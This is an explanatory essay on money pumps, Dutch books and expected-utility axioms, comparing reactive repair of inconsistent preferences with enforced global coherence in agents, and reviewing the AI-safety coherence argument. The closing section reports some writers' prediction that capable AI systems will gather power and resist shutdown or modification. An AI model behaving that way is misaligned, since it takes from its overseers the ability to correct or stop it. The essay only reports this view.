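# Reactive Repair of Preference Inconsistencies versus Enforcing Global Coherence in Agents

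## What are coherence and reactive repair?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Much of the field holds that an agent should be coherent, meaning that its preferences and its confidence in claims about the world satisfy a stated set of axioms. An agent that violates the axioms can often lose something it values through a series of choices that each look good to it at the time. A designer can try to prevent this by enforcing global coherence, which means building the agent to satisfy all the axioms before it acts. In reactive repair, the designer instead lets the agent act, watches for such losses, and corrects only the preferences that caused them.

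The smallest example has three options. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to act on each preference. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and another dollar, and finally A for B and a third dollar, and the agent accepts both times. It now has A again but is $3 poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so it will accept the same trades again and lose another $3 each round. Decision theorists call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

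*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. This assumption blocks the objection that the agent could simply refuse to pay. The size of each payment is therefore unimportant. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* runs the same cycle at a penny a trade, for a loss of three pence a round. An ordinary person could have such preferences. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount in each case for the sake of health. The same drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Each preference has a sensible reason, but together they form a cycle.

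### Preferences, credences and the axioms

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. An agent is indifferent between two options when it regards them as equally good, so that a small bonus added to either would settle the choice. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1; a forecaster who thinks rain three times as likely as no rain has a credence of 0.75 in rain. Utility is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

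EU(X) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Under expected utility theory, an agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as great as EU(Y). No utility function can represent the preferences of the agent with the cycle, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

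- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Offered a job in Leeds and a job in Lyon, it ranks one higher or regards them as exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
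- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y. For an agent that prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to nothing, there is some chance of the $100 that it values the same as a sure $40.

The cycle violates transitivity. An agent violates completeness when it has a preferential gap. For example, it might prefer neither of the two jobs, and still prefer neither if the Leeds job paid an extra £100 a year. An agent that was indifferent between the jobs would prefer the Leeds job with the extra £100.

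The proof of the theorem also gives a method for finding the utilities. Suppose the prizes are a holiday, a bicycle and an umbrella, in that order of preference. Let the holiday have a utility of 1 and the umbrella 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and some gamble between the holiday and the umbrella. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the holiday, the bicycle has a utility of 0.7. The agent will then choose the bicycle over an even chance of the holiday or the umbrella (expected utility 0.5), but will give up the bicycle for an even chance of the holiday or the bicycle (expected utility 0.85). The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale.

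Credences also have axioms. No credence is below 0, and a claim that is certain has a credence of 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences, so an agent that gives one horse a 0.3 chance of winning and another 0.2 must give 0.5 to the claim that one of the two wins. A credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain breaks these rules, since the two must add up to 1. An agent that paid 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each would lose 20 cents whatever the weather, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

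Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives both an agent's credences and its utilities from its preferences. Both are representation theorems, which establish that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that these theorems are mathematics, but money-pump arguments, which are supposed to show that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms, need substantive assumptions that could be false.

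### Where the ideas came from

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, both developed the betting account of credence. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, concludes that they did so completely independently. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti said he had a full version by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Gillies draws largely on de Finetti's exposition in *La prévision* (1937). In the set-up Gillies describes, a psychologist asks a man to name a number q for some event, and only then chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative. The man pays qS and receives S if the event happens. Because he does not know which side of the bet he will be on, setting q above or below his real degree of belief may hurt him, so he does best to name it truthfully.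 The Ramsey–de Finetti theorem states that a set of such numbers is coherent if and only if it satisfies the probability axioms.

"Coherent" in that theorem means that no choice of stakes can guarantee the man a loss. Writers on AI tend to use the word to mean satisfying the axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), for example, treats being coherent as adhering to the axioms of expected utility theory. The theorem makes the two usages interchangeable for credences, but how closely they match for preferences is disputed. It is therefore safer to use "coherence" for satisfying the axioms and "exploitability" for vulnerability to guaranteed loss.

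Gustafsson cites the French mathematician Condorcet, writing in 1785, for preference cycles that arise from majority voting, but credits the first money-pump example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. A department head who knows this offers him each preferred post in turn for a bribe, then starts again. Davidson and colleagues credited this story to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their main objection to such preferences was that Mr. S. has no rational choice, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show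 him paying for what he could have kept. He dates the term "money pump" to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips, and points to a 1955 paper by Lehman for "Dutch book".

### Global enforcement

As an engineering proposal, global enforcement requires an agent to store one utility function and one probability distribution instead of a list of preferences. When a choice comes up, the agent calculates the expected utility of each option and chooses the highest. Its preferences cannot form a cycle, for the same reason that a list of people sorted by height cannot loop back on itself. This method also saves storage. With 1,000 options, an agent that stored a preference for each pair would need 499,500 entries, which could conflict with one another, whereas 1,000 utilities determine every comparison.

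Probabilities are harder to represent compactly. A distribution over 30 yes-or-no claims has to cover more than a billion combinations of answers, unless the designer can find structure that shortens the list. An agent that has the right representation but cannot calculate with it in time will fall back on approximations, which can reintroduce inconsistency.

The designer also still has to decide what the agent should want. To remove the three-option cycle, the designer must reverse one of the preferences. Reversing C over A gives the order A, B, C; reversing A over B gives B, C, A; reversing B over C gives C, A, B. All three orders are coherent, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one. Global enforcement requires the designer to make this kind of choice in advance for every such conflict, including those that no trader would ever have come across.

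### Reactive repair

Reactive repair leaves an agent's stored preferences unchanged until one of them causes trouble. This departs from a standard assumption in the theory, that preferences stay constant throughout a decision problem. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes this assumption, which is reasonable when the question is whether a given set of preferences is rational, but a machine in operation can change its preferences. To repair them reactively, it needs a record of past trades, a test for loss, a rule for what to change, and a limit on how far the change spreads.

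Suppose the agent from the opening example keeps a ledger of what it held, received and paid. A simple test compares its current position with every earlier one and raises an alarm if it has the same goods but less money. The alarm goes off after the third trade, when the agent has A again but $3 less than it started with. If the rule is to reverse the preference behind the most recent trade, which was A over B, the agent now ranks B above C and C above A. Other rules are possible, and choosing among them is a separate problem. If the trader comes back, the agent pays $1 to move from A to C and $1 to move from C to B, then refuses to pay for A. It has now spent $5 in total. By its repaired preferences, $2 of that bought a real improvement and $3 was wasted. A stricter test would examine each trade before the agent accepts it and would stop the third payment.

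The limit on how far a repair can spread matters because preferences overlap. Suppose the agent also preferred A to a fourth option D, and D to B. Those preferences agreed with the old ranking of A over B, but now that the agent prefers B to A, they form a new cycle. If the limit allows one change per detected loss, the new cycle stays until somebody trades around it. If the repair may fix every new inconsistency it creates, it could end up rewriting much of the agent, which would amount to enforcing global coherence in steps.

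The loss test can mistake a change of mind or circumstances for an inconsistency. Davidson and colleagues saw this difficulty in the case of Mr. S. They took his choices as evidence of an irrational ranking, but wrote that they would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after his first two choices. Similarly, an agent that sells its umbrella on a dry morning and buys it back at a higher price when the clouds gather shows the same pattern of trades as the victim of a money pump. The record must therefore include the circumstances of each trade as well as the goods and prices. But if every change of circumstance counts as a new option, no trade ever returns the agent to where it was, and the test never detects an inconsistency. The designer therefore has to decide how finely to describe the options.

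### Designs in between

The closest thing in the AI literature to a direct comparison of the two approaches is a 2008 talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on the drives he expected advanced AI systems to develop. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, observed that markets and natural selection make agents more rational, but only by correcting flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI that examined its own structure would consider every possible vulnerability, and would want to eliminate them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This is an argument from a ten-minute talk, not a finding about any system, and it depends heavily on the condition about resources. If a complete search would take too many resources, an agent reasoning as Omohundro describes would have grounds to fix some flaws and leave others alone.

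Someone other than the agent can also correct its incoherence. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* distinguishes an agent's incentive to reform its own incoherent preferences from the incentive that designers and selection procedures have to produce more coherent agents. A developer might respond to the second incentive by asking a model during training for its credence in a claim and, separately, in the claim's negation, then applying a penalty that grows with the distance between their sum and 1. This pushes the model towards coherence before deployment but does not guarantee it, and works only for questions similar to those in the training sample. A periodic audit is closer to repair. A program searches the agent's stored preferences for cycles at set intervals, whether or not any trader has found them, and changes only the preferences involved.

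| Design | When it acts | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global enforcement | Before operation | Every preference and credence, through one utility function and one distribution | The utilities or probabilities are coherent but mistaken |
| Training penalty | During training | The model's parameters, and so many answers at once | Inconsistencies on questions unlike those in training |
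| Periodic audit | At set intervals | Preferences in the cycles the audit finds | Losses between audits |
| Reactive repair | When a trade reveals an exploitable inconsistency | The few preferences or credences involved | Losses before detection, and new conflicts created by the repair |

The two pure designs are the ends of a range, and a developer can combine them, for instance by training the agent with a penalty and then having it keep a ledger in operation. Auditing every preference before every trade would differ from global enforcement mainly in how the agent stores its preferences. Auditing only after a loss, and only the trades that led to it, would be reactive repair.

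## How do Dutch books and money pumps work?

In a Dutch book, a bookmaker uses an agent's credences as prices for bets that together guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price in dollars equal to its credence in the claim. If its credence is 0.7 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain, a bookmaker can sell it a rain ticket for $0.70 and a no-rain ticket for $0.50. The agent pays $1.20, but exactly one ticket will pay $1, so it loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.3, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for $0.70 and collect $1.

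*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the agent's credences in n claims, and let sⱼ be the number of $1 tickets it buys on claim j, which is negative if it sells them. Then

payoff = s₁(t₁ − q₁) + … + sₙ(tₙ − qₙ)

where tⱼ is 1 if claim j turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. A Dutch book is a choice of s₁, …, sₙ that makes the payoff negative in every possible outcome. With one ticket on each side of the rain question, the payoff is 0.3 − 0.5 if it rains and −0.7 + 0.5 if it does not, which is −0.2 both times.

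### De Finetti's theorem

By de Finetti's theorem, some set of bets guarantees an agent a loss if and only if no probability distribution matches all of the agent's credences. The "only if" direction has a short proof. If a distribution does match the credences, every ticket costs exactly its expected payment under that distribution, so any collection of bets has an expected payoff of zero. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected payoff, so no such collection can exist.

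The second direction matters for the argument that an agent ought to be coherent, because becoming coherent would not help if bookmakers could also trap agents with coherent credences. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) credits the whole equivalence to de Finetti, while *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani) credits the second direction to 1955 papers by Lehman and Kemeny.

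### Measuring exploitability

The $0.20 loss would be $20,000 if the agent bought 100,000 tickets of each kind. For this reason *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. To get a meaningful size, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the bookmaker to one unit of total stake and ask how much profit it can guarantee. This is the agent's exploitability. Write pᵢ for the agent's credence in claim i, bᵢ for the bookmaker's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ for 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker then has to

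maximize v, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ v for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and constraints are linear or can be rewritten as linear, so standard software can solve it. In the rain example, the bookmaker does best by selling half a ticket of each kind. It takes in $0.60 and pays out $0.50, so the exploitability is 0.10.

The nearest coherent credences to 0.7 and 0.5 are 0.6 and 0.4, and each is 0.10 away. The two numbers always agree if distance means the largest change to any single credence. Andrews and Sarkar prove this by duality, which means restating the bookmaker's problem as a second problem with the same answer:

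1. Let π be a probability distribution over the outcomes, and let πᵢ be the probability it gives to claim i. The bookmaker's profit in its worst outcome equals its lowest expected profit under any π, since an average cannot be lower than its lowest term and π may put all its weight on the worst outcome. Exploitability is therefore the maximum over b of the minimum over π of Σᵢ bᵢ(πᵢ − pᵢ).
2. The minimax theorem, a standard result about problems of this form, allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. Now π comes first, and the bookmaker chooses its bets knowing π.
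3. A bookmaker that knows π should put its whole stake on the claim where pᵢ is furthest from πᵢ, and its expected profit is the size of that gap. Exploitability is therefore the smallest value, over all π, of the largest gap |πᵢ − pᵢ|.

The last expression is the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent set. It is zero only if some distribution matches every credence, so the proof also gives the first direction of de Finetti's theorem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) attributes the equivalence to work published between 2002 and 2015.

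Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with a language model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return, in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bookmaker that buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the inconsistency.

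An agent's exploitability depends on which claims the bookmaker can bet on, and adding claims never lowers it. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.5 to each of the three horses in a race that one of them must win. Any two of these credences are coherent together, since the third horse might have no chance. But all three add up to 1.5, so an agent that pays $0.50 for a $1 ticket on each horse spends $1.50, gets back $1, and loses $0.50. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves a version of the distance result for a bettor who can combine only a limited number of claims at a time. Such a bettor can extract only the worst inconsistency within a group of that size. An agent under reactive repair could therefore keep its three credences indefinitely if every bookmaker it met could combine only two claims at a time.

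### Bets spread over time

An agent whose credences are coherent on both Monday and Tuesday can still lose money because of how it updates from one set to the other. Under the standard update rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns E and nothing else should set its new credence in H to its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E.

Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that its barometer will fall tonight. It assigns credence 0.4 to "the barometer falls and it rains tomorrow" and 0.2 to "the barometer does not fall and it rains tomorrow", so its credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6. Conditionalization would raise this to 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5) if the barometer falls and lower it to 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5) if it does not. The agent instead plans to move to 0.7 if the barometer falls and to 0.3 if it does not. Its expected credence in rain after tonight's reading is therefore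 0.5, although its current credence is 0.6.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bookmaker can exploit this gap, following the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis. The bookmaker first sells the agent a rain ticket. The bookmaker also buys the agent's promise to pay, tonight, whatever the agent then thinks a rain ticket is worth. After the barometer reading, the bookmaker buys a rain ticket from the agent at the new price. The agent considers all these prices fair.

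| The agent's trades | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a rain ticket now | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Sells the promise now | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Pays what it promised tonight | −$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Sells a rain ticket tonight | +$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Total, rain or shine | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The two rain tickets cancel out, so tomorrow's weather makes no difference. Reason and colleagues show that if the agent must always be able to cover the contracts it has sold, the most a bookmaker can extract for certain is D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth. D is the distance between the agent's current credences and the average of its planned ones. Here D is 0.1, so the agent can lose about 9% of its starting wealth.

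An agent whose mistakes averaged out would still be exposed to a sure loss. Suppose it planned to move to 0.9 after a fall and 0.3 otherwise, which average 0.6. The bookmaker can then trade on the claim "the barometer falls and it rains", in which the agent's credence is 0.40 now, but its planned credences for tonight average 0.45 (half of 0.9, plus half of zero). The same three trades in reverse cost the agent $0.05. A similar claim exists for every planned departure from conditionalization. Catonini and Lanzani report that conditionalizing, in turn, protects an agent against sure losses of this kind if it starts out regarding every state as possible.

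The philosopher David Christensen objected in 1991 that such losses do not show that an agent is irrational. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, describes his example, in which Christensen and his wife share a bank account but disagree about the weather. If her credence in rain is 0.7 and his is 0.5, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.70 and buy the same ticket from him for $0.50. Their account loses $0.20 whether or not it rains, even though each spouse's credences may be coherent. A bookmaker can make the same bets against one person who holds the two credences at different times. Christensen argued that if two people can disagree without any irrationality, one person's earlier and later credences can too.

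A case from W. J. Talbott, which Miller also reports, supports this. People are nearly certain today of what they had for breakfast, but they expect to be much less certain in a year. A bookmaker could sell someone a ticket that pays out if they ate porridge today and buy it back for less next year, but forgetting a breakfast is hardly irrational. Miller replies that all these losses have the same source. He compares them to Byzantine failures in computer science, in which parts of a system report conflicting values and nothing corrects them. He thinks an ideally rational agent would have no such failures, either at one time or over time, but he does not hold humans to that standard.

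Christensen's objection is a good reason not to treat every loss over time as a sign of irrationality, but the loss is just as large either way. A designer whose machine spends from the same budget today and tomorrow is in the same position as the couple with the joint account, and may want to prevent the loss without settling whether anyone was irrational. In the breakfast case, better memory would prevent it.

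### The pump for transitivity

Money pumps use trades instead of bets. A cycle of strict preferences is the easiest violation of transitivity to exploit, because the agent will pay for every trade. Gustafsson also has a version that works on agents with foresight, which choose now based on what they predict they will choose later. But transitivity can fail without a strict cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, but is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, and so will not pay for either of those trades.

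Gustafsson breaks the ties with small charges. Suppose the drinker would pay up to 10 cents to have three lumps instead of one. The drinker then prefers three lumps with a 4-cent charge to one free lump. They also prefer two lumps with a 2-cent charge to three lumps with a 4-cent charge, because they were indifferent between two and three lumps and two now costs less. For the same reason, they prefer one free lump to two lumps with a 2-cent charge. These three preferences form a strict cycle that a trader can exploit as a money pump.

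The argument assumes that when an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a small charge to one always makes the agent prefer the other. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity, so a critic could accuse him of assuming what he wants to prove. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and stay indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. He answers that such an attitude is like a preferential gap, and that a separate money pump exploits agents with such gaps.

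He also gives a second argument that does without the charges. A draw with three possible results decides which cup the drinker gets:

| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| G₂ | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| G₃ | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

G₁ gives a better cup than G₂ on result 1 and an equally good one on the other two, so the drinker should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, the drinker should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, which is again a strict cycle. This version assumes that a gamble is better if it is at least as good on every result and better on one. Someone who denies transitivity can accept that principle for each pair of gambles, but would have to give it up or accept the cycle when all three are available.

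### The pump for independence

The best-known violations of independence come from choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The columns show what each lottery pays with a given probability:

| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

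Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ because its payoff is certain, and L₄ to L₃ because both are long shots and L₄ has the larger prize. No utility function u allows both preferences. The 89% column is the same within each pair, so it cancels out. Preferring L₁ then requires 0.11u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u($0), and preferring L₄ requires it to be smaller.

Suppose an agent with these preferences would also take $1 million for certain over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. It holds L₄, which is played in two stages. The agent has an 89% chance of getting nothing and an 11% chance of reaching the second stage, where it has a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. A trader announces two offers in advance. The agent can pay $1,000 now to keep L₄ with no further offers. If it refuses and reaches the second stage, it can swap its chance at $5 million for a sure $1 million. The agent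 knows it would accept the swap, so refusing the first offer amounts to choosing L₃. It prefers L₄ even after paying $1,000, so it pays. It could have kept L₄ for free by refusing both offers.

Gustafsson has another pump for people with Allais's preferences who have no view on how the sure million compares with the 10-in-11 chance. The agent starts with a coin toss that yields L₃ on heads and L₂ on tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to exchange L₃ for L₄, or L₂ for L₁, for $2,000. The agent would accept either exchange, so it can expect to end up with a coin toss between L₄ and L₁, less $2,000. But both coin tosses give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, so the agent would spend $2,000 without changing its chances. To avoid this, it accepts the trader's offer to go away for $1,000 before the toss.

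This second pump is more persuasive because it assumes little about the agent's attitude to risk, only that a lottery is worse if every prize in it is smaller by some amount and the chances are unchanged. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts an even stronger principle. A defender can more easily dispute his assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. An agent that planned to refuse every offer and kept to the plan would lose nothing, but Gustafsson thinks that keeping to it would be irrational once the agent prefers to depart from it.

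### Why the argument for continuity is weaker

Continuity rules out preferences that take priority over others however small the probabilities involved. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers two candy bars to one and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death for the second bar. Such a person would pay, say, $1 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. A trader can therefore collect the dollar for removing almost no risk.

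However, the customer's dollar removes a real risk, whereas in the pumps for transitivity and independence, the agent pays for what it could have kept for free. For this argument, Gustafsson needs a further principle, that a rational agent will not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in its chances. He finds it compelling but concedes that it may be less plausible than the principle behind the other pumps, and he calls the result "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who regards death as infinitely worse than losing a candy bar has an obvious reason to reject the principle.

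A true money pump may be impossible for violations of continuity. Gustafsson cites a rule that compares lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome and turns to the next worst only to break ties. An agent following this rule violates continuity but can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and no trader can pump it for a sure loss.

### What coherence does not protect against

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, but they will lose a great deal of money to anyone with ordinary opinions about stocks.

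Catonini and Lanzani prove a less obvious result about agents that update by Bayes' rule, the formula for conditionalization, but have a wrong model of how their evidence arises. In their example, Larry wants to see fireworks but does not know whether they are at the square, the marina or the park. A different bus goes to each place. The buses come in a fixed rotation that has nothing to do with the fireworks, and he takes the first to arrive. If he ends up in the wrong place, he thinks the bus he just missed was probably the right one and gives its destination a credence of ¾. A bookmaker who has followed him offers a bet that pays him $9 if the fireworks are there and costs him $10 if they are at the third place. Given his credences, he expects to gain ¾ × 9 − ¼ × 10 = $4.25, so he accepts.

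Wherever the fireworks are, Larry is equally likely to catch the right bus and make no bet, to win $9, or to lose $10. His expected payoff is (0 + 9 − 10)/3, a loss of about 33 cents. He may win on a given night, so this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense, but a bookmaker who made the same offer to 300 people like Larry could expect to make about $100. Catonini and Lanzani show that Bayesian updating protects an agent from sure losses even if it misjudges how likely each piece of evidence is, as long as it does not believe in states that the evidence has ruled out. To avoid sure expected losses as well, it must update with the correct probabilities for its evidence. The bookmaker only needs a model sufficiently closer to the truth than the agent's. Neither reactive repair nor enforced global coherence would catch Larry's mistake, because his credences can satisfy the probability axioms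 at every step.

Infinite series of offers raise a different problem. Suppose a trader keeps offering an agent a little more money, without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a penalty. Accepting one more offer always gets the agent more money than stopping, so an agent that prefers more money to less seems certain to accept them all and lose. If that were right, money pumps would work against sensible preferences, and being vulnerable to one would not be evidence of irrationality.

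Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would know at the first offer that it would accept all the later ones, so accepting the first would lead to the penalty. It should then refuse the first offer, which contradicts the requirement to accept every offer. This shows that the agent need not incur the penalty, but it leaves open where the agent should stop. Wherever it stops, it gives up a larger sum that it could have had for certain. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not passing up a sure gain. He suggests, only as a sketch, that the agent should refuse even the first offer, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary.

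## Must an unexploitable agent maximise expected utility?

Many writers on AI safety use money pumps and Dutch books to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their reasoning, the coherence argument, has three steps:

1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility, it will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that is worse than another available one by the agent's own preferences.
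2. A sufficiently capable AI system will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. A sufficiently capable AI system will therefore behave as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* why people want an argument like this. Knowing what advanced AI will be like would help them prepare for it, but hypothetical systems are hard to predict with confidence. The coherence argument seems to provide a prediction without requiring any details of how the system works. Writers who accept the argument often also predict that such a system will gather power and resources as a means to its goals, and will resist being shut down or changed.

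Bales's version draws on Omohundro and on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he buys the liver and refuses the machine, he saves one life when he could have saved three for a tenth of the money. No single price on a life explains both choices, because buying the liver makes sense only if a life is worth at least $1 million, and refusing the machine makes sense only if a life is worth at most about $33,000. If Robert wastes nothing, he must act as if a life had one consistent price, even if he never thinks of a number.

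Yudkowsky presents this as one of a large family of "coherence theorems", which link avoiding self-defeating behaviour to having consistent utilities and probabilities. He concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. But he suggests that a powerful machine may still look coherent to people, because they would not be clever enough to spot its mistakes.

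### What the theorems establish

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the first step of the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that no utility function represents an agent with a preferential gap between the jobs in Leeds and Lyon, because the agent's preferences violate completeness. Neither this theorem nor Savage's addresses whether the agent will lose anything as a result.

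The Dutch book theorem concerns guaranteed losses, but it applies only to credences. The job seeker could have coherent credences about rents, salaries and the weather in both cities, and still not rank the jobs. Thornley finds one cited result, the complete class theorem, that links dominated strategies to expected utility. It concerns policies, which specify an action for each thing the agent might observe. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

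Several critics replied that the cited theorems are real and relevant, and that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. One critic offered a short theorem of the required kind. It concerns an agent that has a price for every possible swap and never loses money overall on a series of swaps that returns it to its starting point. If this agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it cannot also be willing to move from C to A for nothing, because the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The assumption that the agent has a price for every swap already excludes preferential gaps, as the critic had also noted.

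The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how to describe it. Both accept that completeness needs its own defence. That defence is important because Gustafsson's argument against intransitive indifference also relies on completeness.

### The pump for preferential gaps

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with preferential gaps, which Gustafsson later discussed. Suppose the agent with the gap between Leeds and Lyon holds an offer from Leeds with an extra £100 a year (A-plus). A recruiter lets it swap this offer for the Lyon job (B), and then swap the Lyon job for the Leeds job without the extra £100 (A). The agent may accept both swaps, since it does not prefer what it gives up to what it gets in either one. It then has a job it likes less than the one it started with. If it decided on each swap by tossing a coin, this would happen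 one time in four.

Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, this agent has no preference that compels it to make either trade. It could refuse one of them without acting against its preferences. Thornley's Caprice Rule takes advantage of this freedom. To state the rule, it helps to represent the agent by several utility functions, with a preferential gap wherever they disagree. Here one function might give more weight to pay and the other to surroundings:

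| Result | Utility when pay matters more | Utility when surroundings matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds with £100 extra | 6 | 4 |
| Lyon | 3 | 6 |
| Leeds | 5 | 3 |

Under the Caprice Rule, the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. It can choose arbitrarily among the rest. Making both swaps scores 5 and 3 on the two utility functions, while refusing both scores 6 and 4, so the agent will not make both swaps. It may keep the better Leeds offer or switch to Lyon and stay there.

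The rule implies a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent with foresight can follow this policy without choosing against its preferences. Suppose the agent passes up A and then faces a choice between B and C. The policy could conflict with its preferences if B were worse than A, so that the agent had to take C, but it preferred B to C. C would then also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have passed up A for a choice between two worse options. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows in advance what trades it will be offered.

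An agent following the Caprice Rule will refuse a swap that completes a money pump, even if it has no preference between the two goods being swapped. One critic thought completeness was easy to defend because a trader could swap such goods in whichever direction helps to complete a pump without the agent objecting. This is true of an agent that accepts every offer it does not dislike.

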